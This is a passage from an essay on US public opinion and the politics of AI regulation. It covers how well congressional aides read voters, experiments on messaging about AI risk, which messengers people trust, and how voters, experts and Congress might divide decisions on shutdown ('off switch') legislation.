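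Congressional staff have a similar problem. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior aides often misjudged what constituents wanted, and that those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. AI companies lobby heavily, so aides could easily underestimate support for regulating them. But neither study covered AI, where opinion is less partisan, so the error could be smaller, or aides could even overestimate support.

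The available evidence on AI is about salience. In a spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The staff were largely right. An aide could know that 86% of voters wanted an off switch and still advise a member of Congress to focus on the cost of living.

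Learning what constituents think can change how legislators vote. Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a state spending proposal in 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. As they report in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. The proposal was simple and the vote was only days away, so the effect might be smaller for a long bill on AI testing.

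National polls are weaker evidence of local opinion, because a member of Congress can always say their district is different. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 2,830 people across ten toss-up districts but published a combined result. If it divided the interviews evenly, it had about 283 per district, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting. That is too imprecise for a close question but precise enough to show a representative that most local voters want guardrails.

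The loop is also easier to break than it was in early 2025, when RAND's experts rated mandatory measures as unpromising. Congress now has detailed bills on testing and shutdown, so supporters can ask members to take a position on specific legislation. Researchers could usefully ask congressional staff and AI experts to estimate public support for those bills, then compare the estimates with polls in the same districts.

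### Messages about AI risk

Campaigners disagree about whether to emphasise extinction or the harm AI does now. Some researchers worry that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked how much various dangers concerned them.

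Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. One concern doesn't seem to crowd out the other in individuals, but it could in Congress, where time is limited. The FRONTIER Act, for example, deals only with catastrophic risk.

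The experiments measured concern shortly after people had read a headline, and such effects can fade. The effects of longer arguments may last longer. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles on subjects other than AI. The articles moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and much of the effect remained a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. A group of policy professionals and other elites also changed their minds, though slightly less. But few people outside an experiment read an entire article by someone they disagree with.

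Greater concern doesn't necessarily produce support for a particular measure. Dreksler and colleagues cite research from 24 countries in which people who worried about automation were more likely to support compensation for lost jobs, but no more likely to support education and retraining. Similarly, warnings about mass unemployment may build support for benefits but do little to build support for safety tests. Messages about extinction face the problem that a quarter of voters in Jain's poll already consider it likely but haven't made it a priority.

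Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real to people, and compares AI with abortion, where polls understated the political damage to Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On a smaller scale, people who had heard little about data centres a year earlier voted against them once someone proposed building one nearby. Explaining the benefits didn't help much. Mills reports that when focus groups heard that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine.

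Messages aimed at legislators may need a different approach. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators on behalf of an AI think tank. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information, and a comparison group received general information about the organisation. Stories and expert information were about equally effective at engaging legislators. However, the experiment measured actions such as clicking on a link, which take much less commitment than voting for a bill.

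### Whom people believe

People say they trust researchers more than companies or politicians. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, found that 69% said the sources they would trust most on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, and international bodies. Far fewer named companies or their leaders. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, but Fathom also found that most people trusted independent experts.

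Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI is low and falling. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do so, up from 62% in 2024. For companies' ability to develop AI responsibly, the figure was 59%, the same as before (University of Georgia, *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey. Democrats distrusted the government more than Republicans did, so some of the decline may reflect who was president.

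People can also distrust the government because they doubt its competence. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 63% of Americans said regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. Hiring more specialists might win people over if that is their main worry, but if they mainly distrust the government's motives, they would probably care more about independent audits and published results.

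People may say they trust a source without being persuaded by it. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show people the same message under different names, assigned at random. A partisan messenger might persuade some audiences better than a trusted professor would. For example, Trump's name may have raised Republican support for government testing in ARI's poll.

Company leaders may be persuasive when they warn about their own products, because doing so seems to go against their interests. But their warnings can also increase distrust. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, said that executives had warned of widespread job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. He found that voters were angrier about a feeling that the world was slipping out of their control than about any specific use of AI.

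Researchers are well placed to explain what a popular measure would and wouldn't do. Most people who want an off switch have probably never heard that it couldn't shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and they might accept that more readily from a scientist than from a company that opposes regulation. A scientist who points out this limitation should also explain what could be done about it, or listeners may conclude that an off switch is useless.

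### Who should decide what

Campaigners often treat public support as a mandate. The Future of Life Institute says its survey "signals a clear mandate" for caution and strong independent oversight. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the AI Policy Institute's sister organisation, concluded from the battleground polls that voters want legislation now. The democratic argument for this is that people who will live with a technology's risks should have a say in how much risk to take, and large majorities in both parties have given roughly the same answer for years.

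The weakness of this position is that the polls seldom specify a law. Politicians could satisfy a demand for "an off switch" with the AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves out open-weight models, and voters might believe the problem was solved. A local ban on data centres is an even clearer case of a popular rule that does little for safety, because a company can build in another county without changing how it tests its models.

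Others would leave the design to specialists. In a discussion that Mills reports, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said the United States needs a dedicated agency that can evaluate AI systems before release. An agency with good staff could avoid many useless rules and update its tests as models changed. But experts have their own interests and values, and their knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

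Experts can also design effective rules that lack public consent. For example, specialists might be right that a guaranteed off switch requires blocking the release of the most capable open-weight models. But businesses, hospitals and researchers would lose tools they rely on, and the public has never seriously debated such a restriction. Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI governance risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness if it ignores what people think. A rule that people resent is easier for the next president to abolish and for companies to evade.

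A third approach, which the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), is for citizens to choose the aims of policy and experts to work out how to achieve them. On this view, the public could set the maximum acceptable chance that a released model causes a disaster, and experts would decide how to test whether a model exceeds it.

The difficulty is that many technical decisions contain a choice of values. Suppose that officials must decide when to shut down a system that may be out of control. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm if it is real and nobody acts, and D the disruption that a shutdown causes. If a shutdown would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when

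p × L > D, or p > D / L

If a shutdown would do $1 billion of damage and an uncontrolled system would do $100 billion, officials should act once the danger is more than 1% likely. Experts can estimate that probability and some of the costs. But the estimate of harm from an uncontrolled system also depends on how much people value lives compared with money, and the estimate of damage from a shutdown depends on whose services they are willing to interrupt. Someone who thought the harm twice as bad would act at 0.5%. An engineer who sets an alarm's threshold makes these value judgements for everyone, possibly without noticing.

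Dividing the work is still the best of the three approaches, as long as elected politicians make the main value choices openly. Congress could write into law which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who may order a shutdown, and leave test methods to an agency that publishes its reasons and invites objections. This would prevent useless rules better than following a poll, and unwanted rules better than leaving everything to experts, but both dangers would remain. Congress may set vague goals to avoid an argument, leaving the difficult choices to the agency, and most Americans already doubt that the government can regulate AI.

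Pollsters could test whether voters consent to the actual rule before it becomes law. They could describe the AI Kill Switch Act to one random group of voters as Lieu's office presents it, and tell a second group about the open-weight gap, the disruption a shutdown might cause and who would give the order. A third group could judge a stronger version that also blocked the release of the most powerful open-weight models. If 80% supported the bill with its gaps explained but only 45% supported the stronger version, Congress would have good evidence that voters consent to a switch for hosted systems, and would know that it still had to persuade them to block open-weight releases.
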